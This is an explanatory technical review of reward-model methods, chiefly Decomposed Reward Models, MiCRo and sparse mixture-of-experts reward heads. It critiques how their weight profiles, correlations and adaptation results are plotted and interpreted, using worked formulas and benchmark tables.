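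Reward models still made better backbones. Gemma-2B-RM reached 90.0% on RPR with DRMs, about 10 points more than the chat model, which has more than four times as many parameters.

### How many examples and heads

Luo and colleagues also varied the size of the adaptation set and the number of heads. Accuracy rose with more examples and levelled off on RewardBench at about 15 per section. With three examples, accuracy was unstable, and fewer heads sometimes gave better results. They suggest that a few comparisons are not enough to weight many heads correctly, and that each extra head makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the examples.

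With enough examples, accuracy rose with the number of heads up to about 100, then levelled off. The trends were similar on both backbones. The main results use 100 heads and, on RewardBench, 15 examples. These are the values at which the curves flatten on the test benchmarks themselves, so these results may slightly overstate accuracy.

The plateau means that 50 of Gemma-2B's 2,048 components were enough for these tests. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the most meaningful directions are among the first ones, but leave open whether the last components contain only noise. The weighting formula could also produce a similar plateau, because a component with little variance gives both answers nearly the same score, so its head and its reverse get almost equal weights and cancel. Adding such components would barely change the total, even if some of them predicted preferences well.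 Dividing each head's scores by their standard deviation before weighting could let these low-variance components contribute more.

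## What the weight profiles of Decomposed Reward Models show

A Decomposed Reward Model gets a separate weight profile for each benchmark category, based on 5 or 15 labelled pairs. Luo and colleagues plot these profiles and interpret them as showing what kind of preference each category requires. The accuracy results don't depend on that interpretation, so it needs separate evidence. The weighting formula also makes the plots harder to interpret than they look.

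### The two plots

The first plot shows weight profiles for RewardBench, with Gemma-2B-RM as the backbone. It has one bar for each of 100 heads. The descriptions below are based on the paper's text.

| Section | Where the weight is |
|---|---|
| Chat | Mainly on the first few heads, which have the most variance |
| Hard chat | Spread more uniformly |
| Safety | Spread more uniformly |
| Reasoning | More on heads 1 to 50 |

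Luo and colleagues conclude that the sections differ in their "preference requirements".

The second plot is a matrix of Pearson correlations between the profiles of different categories. The correlation is 1 if two profiles rise and fall together across the heads, and −1 if one rises exactly where the other falls. Storytelling correlates at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity. Scientific rigour correlates at −0.46 with chat and −0.35 with storytelling. Many other pairs are within 0.1 of zero. Luo and colleagues suggest that highly correlated categories may be redundant, and that scientific rigour may conflict with other preferences.

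### How tall a bar can be

The printed formula for the weights has the same exponential form as HyRe's. Head k's weight is proportional to e^(−L_k), where L_k is the head's average log loss on the adaptation set. This makes e^(−L_k) the geometric mean of the probabilities that the head gave to the actual choices. If the set contains two choices and a head gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its weight before normalization is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

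A head that scores both answers equally is uninformative and gets 0.5, while a perfect head gets at most 1. No head can therefore have more than twice the weight of an uninformative one. There is no similar limit on how much less weight a head can have, because a single confident mistake can bring its value close to zero.

With 100 heads, this formula leaves little room for the weight to concentrate on a few of them. If one head is perfect, its reverse gets almost nothing. If the other 98 are uninformative, the perfect head's weight is 1 / (1 + 98 × 0.5), or 2%, and the uninformative ones have 1% each. Five perfect heads would have 10% in total. The weight for chat probably couldn't fall mainly on the first few heads unless most of the others made confident mistakes.

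HyRe, the method Luo and colleagues build on, sums the losses instead of averaging them, which makes a large difference. The table compares a head with an average loss of 0.40 to an uninformative head, whose loss is 0.69.

| Loss in the formula | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|
| Average, any number of examples | 1.3 |
| Sum over 5 examples | 4.3 |
| Sum over 15 examples | 77 |

This one head could have 44% of the weight among 98 uninformative heads with the sum over 15 examples, but 1.3% with the average. The paper gives the average without explanation of the change from HyRe, so the experiments may have used either. If a plot has a bar more than twice as tall as those of uninformative heads, its weights were not computed with the average.

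Averaging over n examples is the same as summing with a temperature of n, so the printed formula implies a temperature of 15 on RewardBench and 5 on RPR. High temperatures slightly reduced HyRe's accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, but those tests used error counts, and HyRe's heads, unlike those of Decomposed Reward Models, have no reverses.

Averaging the losses puts profiles from 5 and 15 examples on the same scale and reduces the effect of outliers. A mistake that adds 12 to a head's total loss divides its weight by about 160,000 under the sum, but only by 2.2 under the average of 15 examples. However, the weights no longer reflect the model's certainty. If the examples keep following the same pattern, a hundred of them give the same profile as five, so an even profile doesn't indicate that the user has labelled too few pairs.

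The scale of the margins is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues normalise the features using the adaptation set before computing the losses, but they don't specify how. If they scale each pair's difference vector to length 1, the squared margins on the 50 components sum to at most 1. A typical margin is then no larger than 0.14, and a typical bar is within about 7% of the average height, whatever the category. Scaling each feature to unit variance could produce much larger margins and a much more uneven plot.

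### Why an even profile can hide a clear preference

The 100 heads are 50 principal components and their reverses, so the ranking of answers depends only on the difference between each head's weight and the weight of its reverse. The made-up example below uses three components and assumes each has the same margin on every labelled pair.

| | Margin | Weight of head | Weight of reverse | Net weight |
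|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | +0.4 | 0.200 | 0.134 | +0.066 |
| Component 2 | −0.2 | 0.150 | 0.183 | −0.033 |
| Component 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |

The effective number of heads is 5.95 out of 6, so the profile is almost perfectly even. The model still clearly rewards high scores on component 1 and, with half the weight, low scores on component 2. It gives component 3 no net weight. The net weights are small, but multiplying them all by 100 would not change which answer scores highest.

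If all three margins were zero, the model would have no preference, every weight would be 0.167, and the effective number would be 6. In a bar plot, the two models would be hard to tell apart.

This is also why a high temperature should do less harm here than in HyRe. With near-uniform weights, HyRe ranks answers as it did before it had any examples. In a Decomposed Reward Model, the uniform part of the weights cancels, and a higher temperature shrinks the net weights but barely changes their proportions. The 90% accuracy on RPR is therefore compatible with nearly flat profiles.

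Bars also depend on how much a component's margins vary. For small margins,

e^(−L) ≈ ½ e^(±M/2 − V/8)

where M is the component's average margin and V is the average of its squared margins. The sign is plus for the head and minus for its reverse. A non-zero M raises one bar and lowers the other, while V lowers both.

If a component has a margin of +3 on half the examples and −3 on the other half, e^(−L) is 0.21 for both the head and its reverse, compared with 0.5 for an uninformative head. Both bars are short even though the component separates the answers strongly, because it does so in opposite directions on different pairs. The first components have the most variance in the training data, so their bars are the most likely to be short for this reason.

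### Which heads are numbers 1 to 50?

The pattern for reasoning depends on the order in which the plot lists the heads. If the 50 components come first and their reverses second, the lean towards heads 1 to 50 would mean that, for most components, the direction the PCA software returned fits reasoning better than the opposite direction. But the software chooses between the two directions by convention. Flipping the signs of half the components would move their bars to the other side of the plot without changing the ranking of any answers.

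The plot may instead show 100 different components in order of variance. Luo and colleagues call its bars the "top 100 decomposed reward heads". They use almost the same phrase for the heads in their table of best single heads, and they rank those heads by eigenvalue. In that case, reasoning relies more on the components with more variance. This finding would be weaker than it sounds, because components with little variance barely separate the answers, and their weights stay close to average in any category.

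The table of best heads fits this second order better. Across the two reward-model backbones, it lists 14 different heads as the best on at least one category. Only one of them, head 74 in Luo and colleagues' first version, is numbered above 50. If the second half consisted of reverses and the signs were random, about seven of the 14 would be numbered above 50, and the probability of finding at most one would be about 0.1%. However, the table covers heads tested without adaptation, whereas the profiles come from adapted models, which do include the reverses. The two may therefore use different orders, and the text doesn't make clear whether they do.

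### Do the profiles match the accuracy results?

If the shape of a profile reflected what a section requires, sections with similar profiles should have similar results. The table shows percentage accuracy for the backbone in the plot, after adaptation to 15 examples per section.

| Section | Profile | Single trained head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | Decomposed Reward Model |
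|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | First few heads | 94.4 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| Hard chat | More uniform | 46.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| Safety | More uniform | 75.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Reasoning | Heads 1 to 50 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 87.2 |

Hard chat and safety have similarly even weight profiles, but adaptation helped much more on hard chat. It raised accuracy there by 18.3 points, or about 83 of the 456 pairs. On safety, it added only 2.4 points, less than the standard deviation across adaptation sets (3.0 points), and the uniform random heads did better than the principal components.

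The weight profiles for hard chat and safety may be even for different reasons. In hard chat, the two answers to a prompt are often alike, so most heads would have small margins. In the safety section, a head that favours refusals ranks the answers correctly for dangerous prompts and incorrectly for harmless ones, so its average margin over 15 mixed examples could be close to zero even if each margin is large.

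HyRe's results support the explanation for safety. Lee and colleagues computed a far more concentrated profile for Do Not Answer than for offensive requests, although both subsets belong to the safety section. A single profile for the whole section would hide such differences.

An even profile also doesn't show that a section needs many heads. On hard chat, head 3 alone is right on 66.0% of the pairs, slightly more than the weighted combination. The printed formula could not have put all the weight on head 3, because even a perfect head gets only about 2% of the weight when most of the others are uninformative.

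The chat result fits its profile more easily. Head 0 alone scores 95.0%, so it makes sense that the first few heads get more weight. But the trained head already scored 94.4%, and adaptation added less than a point. Chat therefore has the most concentrated profile but the smallest gain, the opposite of the pattern in HyRe. Four sections are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that concentration doesn't reliably predict gains.

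Gains also depend on the backbone. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the single trained head to the Decomposed Reward Model.

| Section | Gemma-2B-RM | Llama3-8B-RM | gemma-2-9b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Hard chat | +18.3 | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| Safety | +2.4 | −0.6 | +8.7 |
| Reasoning | +11.3 | −0.6 | +10.7 |

Safety scores rose by 8.7 points with the chat model as the backbone, but little or not at all with the two reward models. Each backbone has its own principal components, so head 12 on one is unrelated to head 12 on another. The bar plot shows how one backbone represents these sections, and the profiles could have different shapes on another.

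A component's contribution depends on its margin as well as the height of its bar, and the first components tend to have the largest margins. When margins are small, a component whose scores differ ten times as much as another's, with equal consistency, gets ten times the net weight and so contributes about a hundred times as much. The first few components may well dominate the decisions in all four sections, including those with even profiles.

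### What a correlation between profiles measures

If the profiles include the reverses and the margins are small, each bar differs from the average height of 1% by an amount proportional to the component's average margin, with a head and its reverse on opposite sides of that average. The correlation between two profiles is then the cosine of the angle between the two categories' mean feature differences, restricted to the 50 components. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, and −0.46 to about 117 degrees.

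#### Negative correlations

At 117 degrees, changing an answer in exactly the direction that one category favours lowers its score in the other. But a change in the direction halfway between the two raises both scores, each by 52% of the largest increase a change of that size could produce. For two unrelated preferences, at 90 degrees, the figure is 71%. Every gain in one category comes at the expense of the other only when the directions are exactly opposite.

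A made-up example shows how a negative correlation can arise without a conflict between values. The numbers are average margins on three components, which have clear meanings in this example.

| | Length | Evidence | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Chat | −0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |

The correlation between the two profiles is about −0.64, and all of it comes from length. The preferred answers were longer in the rigour examples and shorter in the chat examples. At the same length, an answer with more evidence and a friendlier tone would score higher in both categories.

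RPR's opposing criteria could also produce negative correlations. If one of an item's two criteria belongs to scientific rigour and the other to storytelling, the same two answers can appear in both categories with the labels swapped, which pushes the two profiles in opposite directions. The correlation of −0.35 may partly reflect how often the dataset pairs these criteria. This pairing can't explain the correlation of −0.46 with chat, because the chat pairs come from RewardBench.

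A correlation of −0.46 could also arise by chance. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.14 for 50 dimensions but 0.45 for five. If the first few components have most of the large margins, the effective number of dimensions may be closer to five. In five dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of −0.46 or lower about 18% of the time. The four sections and five categories form 36 pairs, so a few correlations this negative would be unsurprising.

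#### Positive correlations

The correlations of 0.87 are harder to attribute to chance, since random directions in five dimensions reach that value only about 1% of the time. The interpretation is also plausible, because jokes and unusual phrasing are common in good stories and rare in serious explanations.

However, two profiles can match without any shared preference. Suppose that in two categories, component 1 has margins of +3 and −3 equally often, while components 2 and 3 give both answers the same score. In both profiles, component 1 and its reverse have weights of about 0.09, and the other four heads have 0.21. The profiles have a correlation of 1, but every net weight is zero. High-variance components could raise the correlations between many categories in this way. The effect is probably limited in these data, because it would raise nearly all the correlations and many are close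 to zero.

Even a genuine correlation of 0.87 would not make two categories redundant. Storytelling and humour, for instance, have different best single heads. A direct test would rank the humour pairs with the storytelling profile and compare the accuracy with that of humour's own profile. If the two were close, one category would be enough for this model.

### How to make the plots more informative

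The simplest improvement is to plot each component's net weight as one bar, with negative values below the axis. This removes the uniform part that cancels and the effect of V on components with no net preference, so a model with no preference would have no visible bars. The correlation matrix should use net weights too. The signs of the net weights would still depend on the software's convention, so each component would need a few high-scoring and low-scoring answers beside it to show what its two directions mean.

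The bars also need error ranges. Luo and colleagues drew 20 adaptation sets per category to measure the spread in accuracy, and they could use the same draws to calculate a range for each weight and each correlation. They don't say whether the plotted profiles come from one draw or an average.

A baseline with shuffled labels would show how much of a profile's shape is due to chance. To build it, one would randomly swap the preferred and rejected answers within the adaptation set and recompute the weights, repeating this many times. Shuffling keeps the size of each margin but makes its sign random. If a typical margin is 1, the average of 15 shuffled margins typically differs from zero by 0.26, which is enough to give a head 1.3 times the weight of its reverse. With five examples, the average typically differs from zero by 0.45, and the ratio is 1.6. Bars within this range are weak evidence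 of a preference.

Researchers could test whether chat relies on the first few heads by removing them and measuring how far accuracy falls on chat and on the other sections. If accuracy fell just as far on hard chat and safety, the difference between the profiles would have little practical meaning.

It would also help to compute each profile on pairs from a second source, because the "humour" profile currently describes 84 RPR pairs and how GPT-4 Turbo wrote them. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, the forum audit of ArmoRM's heads, similarly argues that whether named heads can be interpreted depends on the test data as well as the model. If humour pairs written by people gave a similar profile, there would be more reason to attribute it to humour rather than the dataset.

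## Routers that spread or concentrate weight: MiCRo and sparse mixture-of-experts

The shape of a Decomposed Reward Model's weight profile depends partly on the formula that computes it. When a router computes the weights, the training objective can also affect the profile's shape. In a mixture of experts, a router weights several specialised parts, here the heads. MiCRo's objective rewards even weights, while a sparse mixture-of-experts model's objective rewards concentrated ones. The two systems share an architecture, so comparing them on the same data shows how much of a profile's shape comes from training.

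### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

ArmoRM's heads learn from ratings of named qualities. Shen and colleagues wanted heads for different preferences without paying for such ratings, so MiCRo learns its heads and router together from ordinary preference pairs. It assumes that each label comes from one of K hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function. The router estimates from the prompt how likely each group is, and each head scores answers as one group would. If m_k is head k's margin, the probability of the person's choice is

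P = Σ a_k σ(m_k), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

and training minimises −ln P.

ArmoRM averages the heads' scores and then converts the result to a probability, whereas this mixture converts first and then averages. The order can change which answer wins, because converting first limits how much one head's large score can outweigh the others. Suppose three heads have equal weights, one scores answer A 4 points above answer B, and the other two score B 1.5 points above A. Averaging the scores gives A a lead of 0.33 and a 58% chance of winning. Averaging the probabilities (98%, 18% and 18%) gives A only a 45% chance.

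The mixture also lets heads keep minority preferences. The gradient of the loss with respect to m_k is −a_k p_k (1 − p_k) / P, where p_k = σ(m_k) is the probability head k gave to the actual choice. If a head gave that choice 1%, its gradient is about a twenty-fifth as large as that of a head with the same weight that gave it 50%. Training therefore barely changes a head that gives a label very low probability, in effect treating the label as coming from another group.

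### What the theorem on single reward functions proves

Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a lower bound on the loss of a single reward function. Let p_k now be the probability that group k prefers the first of two answers, and let ρ be the smallest share of the population that any group may have. The bound is

loss ≥ H + 2ρK × (variance of p_k across the groups)

H is the loss that would remain if the model knew everyone's group, since people in the same group don't always agree either.

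Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one prefers the first answer 90% of the time while the other prefers it 10% of the time. Then ρK is 1 and the variance is 0.16, so the extra loss is at least 0.32. Without information about the group, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693. With that information, the loss would fall to 0.325, so the actual extra loss is 0.368.

As printed, however, the theorem averages each group's probabilities over many pairs of answers before taking the variance. It assumes that a language model generates both answers independently, so each answer is as likely to come first as second. Every group's average is therefore exactly 50%, whatever its preferences. The variance is then zero, and the bound gives no information about disagreement. Taking the variance for each pair first and then averaging, as in the example, fixes this, and the rest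 of the proof still works.

The proof of the repaired bound doesn't depend on the prediction coming from a single reward function, so the bound applies to any model whose input doesn't identify a person's group. In the example, a mixture whose router sees only the prompt would also have to predict 50%. Adding heads can't remove this error without information about the user, which MiCRo gets in a second training stage.

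### Even weights first, then Hedge

In the first stage, Shen and colleagues add a term to the loss to stop any one head from dominating:

α Σ a_k ln a_k, with α = 0.5

This is minus half the profile's entropy, so lowering it makes the weights more even. It applies to each prompt separately, so it is lowest when the profile is even on every prompt, not just when use of the heads is balanced overall.

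The pull toward even weights is strong. With ten heads, giving all the weight to one head adds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, more to the loss than weighting them evenly. Going from 50% guesses to perfect predictions lowers the log loss by only 0.69, so even perfect predictions would not normally justify full concentration.

The second stage gives the router a written description of what the user wants, such as "easy-to-follow instructions", along with the prompt. The heads stay fixed. For each labelled pair, the Hedge algorithm from online learning computes target weights

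target_k ∝ a_k e^(−L_k/τ)

where a_k is the router's current weight and L_k is head k's log loss on that pair. The router then trains to reproduce these targets. HyRe's update has a similar form, but it produces one profile for a whole adaptation set. Hedge produces a target for each pair, and the router learns to predict suitable weights from the text. A new user therefore has to state a preference but doesn't have to label any comparisons.

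Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the targets extremely concentrated. Suppose three heads with equal weights assign probabilities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60 to the actual choice. At τ = 1, the targets are 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. At τ = 0.001, the first head gets about 290,000 times the weight of the second, although their probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

The winner is nearly always the head with the largest margin in favour of the preferred answer, so heads with widely spread scores have an advantage. After training, a head's weight is roughly the share of similar examples on which it won, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that what the head measures accounts for 60% of what the user cares about.

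### MiCRo's results

Shen and colleagues first tested each head alone. The table shows the accuracy of three of the ten RPR heads and of a single reward model trained on the same pairs.

| | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Storytelling | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 47.2% | 33.3% | 68.1% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Head 4 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
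| Head 8 | 28.3% | 21.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| Head 9 | 92.5% | 89.3% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 94.0% |

Head 4 suits someone who wants a clear, rigorous answer, and head 8 suits someone who wants an imaginative one. The best heads for each of nine attributes averaged 92.1%, but the researchers picked them using the test pairs.

The router was then trained with 50 labelled examples per attribute. The "fixed weights" model is a mixture that uses the same weights for every prompt. Preference-700K is a large collection of preference pairs from public datasets.

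| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | Fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |

MiCRo scored highest in every row, but its 16-point lead over the single model in the second row is unusual. A single model trained on RPR without the criteria gets contradictory labels. The single model's score on RPR rose to 80.0% when it was trained on preference-700K instead, which left MiCRo only a point ahead.

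The router also seems to be the weaker part of the system. It reached 82.2% on RPR, while HyRe's update reached 89.7% with the same heads, although that update used labelled pairs from the test set.

### Sparse mixture-of-experts: three added terms

To find out what such heads learn, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept MiCRo's architecture, backbone and mixture loss and changed only the added terms. Their plain model has none, and their MiCRo model has the term for even weights. Their sparse model has three:

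| Term | What it adds to the loss | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Local sparsity | The entropy of each prompt's profile, divided by ln K | 0.5 |
| Global balance | Minus the entropy of the average profile over a batch of prompts, divided by ln K | 0.5 |
| Head diversity | The average squared correlation between two heads' margins | 2.0 |

The first term concentrates each prompt's weight on a few heads. Alone, it would let the router send every prompt to the same head, so the second term rewards using all the heads across different prompts. Weighting the heads equally on every prompt would satisfy the second term but not the first. Both terms are optimized when each prompt goes to one head and each head gets an equal share of the prompts.

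Unlike these two terms, the diversity term requires the heads to differ, by penalising heads whose margins rise and fall together across the pairs. It squares the correlation, so it penalises exact opposites as much as exact copies.

### Can the router find topics without labels?

The first test used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains pairs of Reddit replies. Wang, Mu and colleagues sorted 16 forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained models with five heads on 36,000 pairs without category labels.

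They then labelled each head with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. Purity is the share of the head's top 50 test prompts that belong to that category. Specialisation is the head's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five heads on the same category. The results are averages over three runs.

| | Plain | MiCRo | Sparse |
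|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy, divided by ln 5 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Effective number of heads per prompt | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Correlation between heads' margins | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation, in points | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

Only the sparse model had at least one head for each category. MiCRo's purity is not far above chance, since 41% of the test prompts are academic and a head labelled "academic" would have about 41% purity with random weights.

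The plain model's weights are almost as even as MiCRo's, although no term in its loss encourages this. This is probably because its heads are too similar for training to shift weight toward any of them. The gradient of the mixture loss with respect to the router's logit for head k is −a_k (p_k − P) / P, where a_k is the head's weight, p_k is the probability it gives the actual choice, and P is the weighted average of these probabilities across heads. If every head gives the actual choice the same probability, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

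*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) includes a theorem that even a weak advantage for one expert draws routing weight towards it, which can be enough to break a tie. In a reward model, the router's only input is the prompt, so a head must have an advantage on a recognisable kind of prompt to draw weight this way.

Two prompts illustrate the sparse model's profiles. The first is a question about whether there is a real reason to crush garlic ten minutes before cooking it, and the second is about why Norse paganism died out in the Marvel Comics world, where Thor actually visited Earth.

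| Prompt | Head 0, academic | Head 1, academic | Head 2, professional | Head 3, cooking | Head 4, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.000 |
| Thor | 0.178 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.822 |

The smaller weights make sense too. The garlic question is partly about chemistry, and Head 1 got 97% of the weight on a question about electron shells. Head 0 got 78% on a question about the history of philosophy. These examples may be clearer than most because the researchers chose them.

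#### Topics and preferences

The labels describe what people ask about, not what they like in an answer. A weight of 0.877 on the cooking head doesn't show whether that head rewards short recipes or long explanations, because the router doesn't take the answers as input.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each head using the answer pairs for which the head's weight times the size of its margin is largest. A language model summarises what those pairs have in common. For Reddit data, this produced descriptions such as "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", while descriptions based on routing weights covered topics such as baking or the lore of fictional worlds.

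In one trained model, a head agreed with the full model's choice on 93% of the pairs where its contribution was largest, compared with 78% of the pairs where its weight was largest. Part of this difference is automatic, because a large contribution pulls the total in its own direction. Removing the head changed the model's choice on about 8% of the pairs in either set, so the pairs selected by contribution did not depend more on the head than those selected by weight.

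### Concentrated weights on similar heads

Wang, Mu and colleagues also trained models with different combinations of the three terms, using a single run on SHP for each. The second column gives the effective number of heads for a typical prompt, and the third gives the same measure for the average profile.

| Terms | Heads per prompt | Heads overall | Correlation | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
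| None | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.56 | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| Sparsity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 54.8% | −0.6 |
| Balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 43.2% | −0.3 |
| Sparsity and balance | 1.2 | 4.9 | 0.78 | 43.2% | 0.1 |
| All three | 1.4 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 5.8 |

The fourth row is the most useful for interpreting plots because its heads would look specialized in a plot but show little sign of specializing. The penalty makes the router put nearly all the weight for each prompt on one head, and different prompts use different heads. However, the heads' margins are more strongly correlated than in the plain model, and purity is close to chance.

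An even profile can also mislead, because a router may have learned to recognise topics even if its weights vary too little to affect many choices. The first row has nearly even weights but a purity of 74.4%, because purity depends on how a head's weights rank the prompts, not on how much the weights differ. Purity also varies a lot between runs, since the plain model's average over three runs was 60.8%.

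In *Beyond Routing Weights*, which used 20 heads on Reddit data, the plain model's heads were even more alike. Without the added terms, a head agreed with the full model on 99.8% of the pairs with its largest contributions, and removing it changed only 0.02% of the choices. Removing one of 20 evenly weighted heads would rarely change a choice anyway, but the near-perfect agreement suggests that the heads differed little.

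### Changing a weight to test a head

If a head has the role its weights suggest, raising its weight should change the model's choices in a predictable direction. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this on RPR with ten heads. Each training prompt included the criterion for the preferred answer, such as clarity. For the test, they removed the criterion from the prompts and changed the weights by hand.

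For each of 17 attributes, they picked the head whose 100 highest-weight examples included the most cases of that attribute. They removed that head and recorded which pairs the model got right and wrong. They then gave the head a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, reducing the other heads' weights to keep the total the same. The desired flip rate is the share of wrong choices that became right, and the undesired flip rate is the share of right choices that became wrong.

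Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 humour pairs right without its humour head. Raising the head's weight corrects 20 of the 40 errors, a desired rate of 50%, and makes 6 of the 60 correct choices wrong, an undesired rate of 10%. Both rates are needed because a head that reversed every choice would have a desired rate of 100% but would make every correct choice wrong.

The sparse model had the highest desired rate, 4.2 points above the next best model on average, and it kept the undesired rate low. When the chosen head had all the weight, the desired rate exceeded 60%. That head alone then determines every prediction, so this figure is its accuracy on pairs that the other nine heads together got wrong. This is modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

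This is stronger evidence about a head's role than a plot of weights. A router can send all the humour prompts to one head even if that head is a copy of the others. The plot would look just as convincing, but raising that head's weight would change nothing. In the sparse model, even randomly chosen heads changed many choices, which shows that its heads differ. Heads chosen by attribute produced more of the desired changes, so the weights do help to identify the heads' roles.

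Those roles were easier to find here than they would be in ordinary data because the training prompts stated the criterion, so the router could learn to associate words such as "humorous" with a particular head.

#### SARM: one fixed weight per feature

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on SARM, a model that has no router. SARM uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. On an 8B backbone, SARM has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any answer. To compute the reward, SARM multiplies each active feature's strength by a weight and adds up the results.

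SARM's weights are the same for every prompt, but which features are active depends on the prompt and answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to describe what activates each feature. A feature labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight.

Multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant raised the rewards of the preferred answers to safety prompts, while the rewards of all other answers hardly changed as a group. But that group combined the rejected safety answers with answers to every other kind of prompt. The rewards of the rejected safety answers could have risen just as much without being noticeable in such a large group, and the model's choices would then have stayed the same. Counting how many choices changed would settle whether this happened.

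### Adapting to new preferences with 50 examples

Wang, Mu and colleagues next tested whether different heads make a model easier to personalise. They trained 20-head models on preference-700K, froze the heads, and used Hedge to adapt the router to each of seven RPR attributes with 50 labelled examples. HyRe used its own update instead of Hedge. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven attributes.

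| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8% | 64.1% | 15.3 |
| Plain | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5% | 49.5% | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

All the models started below 50% because they tended to favour factual, rigorous answers, which is the wrong choice when the criterion is humour or creativity. The sparse model improved from 30% to 81% on humour and from 31% to 74% on linguistic creativity. Just five examples produced an average gain of about 14 points.

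The sparse, plain and MiCRo models have the same architecture and adaptation method, so the difference between them must come from training. As with HyRe, reweighting can't help if every head scores the serious answer higher than the funny one. The diversity term makes it more likely that some head scores the funny answer higher.

ArmoRM's result is harder to interpret. Its accuracy on five of the seven attributes was exactly the same before and after the update, so the update may have barely changed its weights. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether its heads could capture these preferences.

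The sparse model's advantage also depends on the backbone and the training data:

| Backbone and training data | Sparse | Plain | MiCRo | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, preference-700K | 72.1% (+25.8) | 53.5% (+9.6) | 53.3% (+9.4) | 49.5% (+6.0) |
| Qwen 8B, preference-700K | 80.2% (+36.1) | 65.9% (+21.5) | 46.7% (+2.9) | 47.9% (+3.7) |
| Llama 3B, LMArena | 79.2% (+21.8) | 78.7% (+16.4) | 76.4% (+15.2) | 80.0% (+17.0) |

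The sparse model gained the most each time, but its gain ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 times the plain model's. With training data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, HyRe finished slightly ahead.

The differences were smaller in a test with five simulated users, each defined by a different weighting of ten reward models. Adaptation raised the sparse model's accuracy by 2.5 points, to 94.1%, and lowered the accuracy of the plain and MiCRo models by just under a point.

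#### Why these scores don't compare with those of Decomposed Reward Models

The 90.0% that Decomposed Reward Models reached on RPR with five examples per category isn't directly comparable to the 72.1% reached with 50. Luo and colleagues used five attributes instead of seven, different backbones, and adaptation examples from the test data. The test behind the 72.1% result was also evidently much harder, since the single-head model of Wang, Mu and colleagues scored 45%, while Luo and colleagues' single-head baselines scored 71% and 84% on the two reward-model backbones.

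ArmoRM scored 84.0% on RPR in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but 42.2% before adaptation in those of Wang, Mu and colleagues. The attributes in the two studies overlap, so the gap probably arose mainly because Shen and colleagues included the criterion in the prompt. Pitis and colleagues found that such context generally helps preference models, though the models sometimes ignore it. Ranking the systems fairly would require testing them all with the same backbone, prompts, attributes and examples.

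### The cost in accuracy

On SHP, the sparse model was 2.7 points less accurate than the plain one, or about 40 of the 1,497 test pairs. On preference-700K, it was only 1.0 point less accurate, with 83.8% against 84.8%. That loss is small compared with the gain of almost 19 points over the plain model after adaptation on RPR, but a developer who plans to use one reward model for everyone would benefit little from that gain.

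Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute most of the loss on SHP to imperfect routing. In one run, head 4 was the most accurate on academic prompts, at 69.5%, but got only 24% of the weight. Head 0 was 65.8% accurate and got 36%. On professional prompts, the most accurate head got 25% of the weight and a slightly less accurate one got 55%.

Sending all these prompts to the best head would not help, however, because the full model scored higher than any of its heads alone, with 70.5% on academic prompts and 70.3% on professional ones. Better routing would have to pick the right head for each prompt, and the experiments don't measure how much that could raise the scores.

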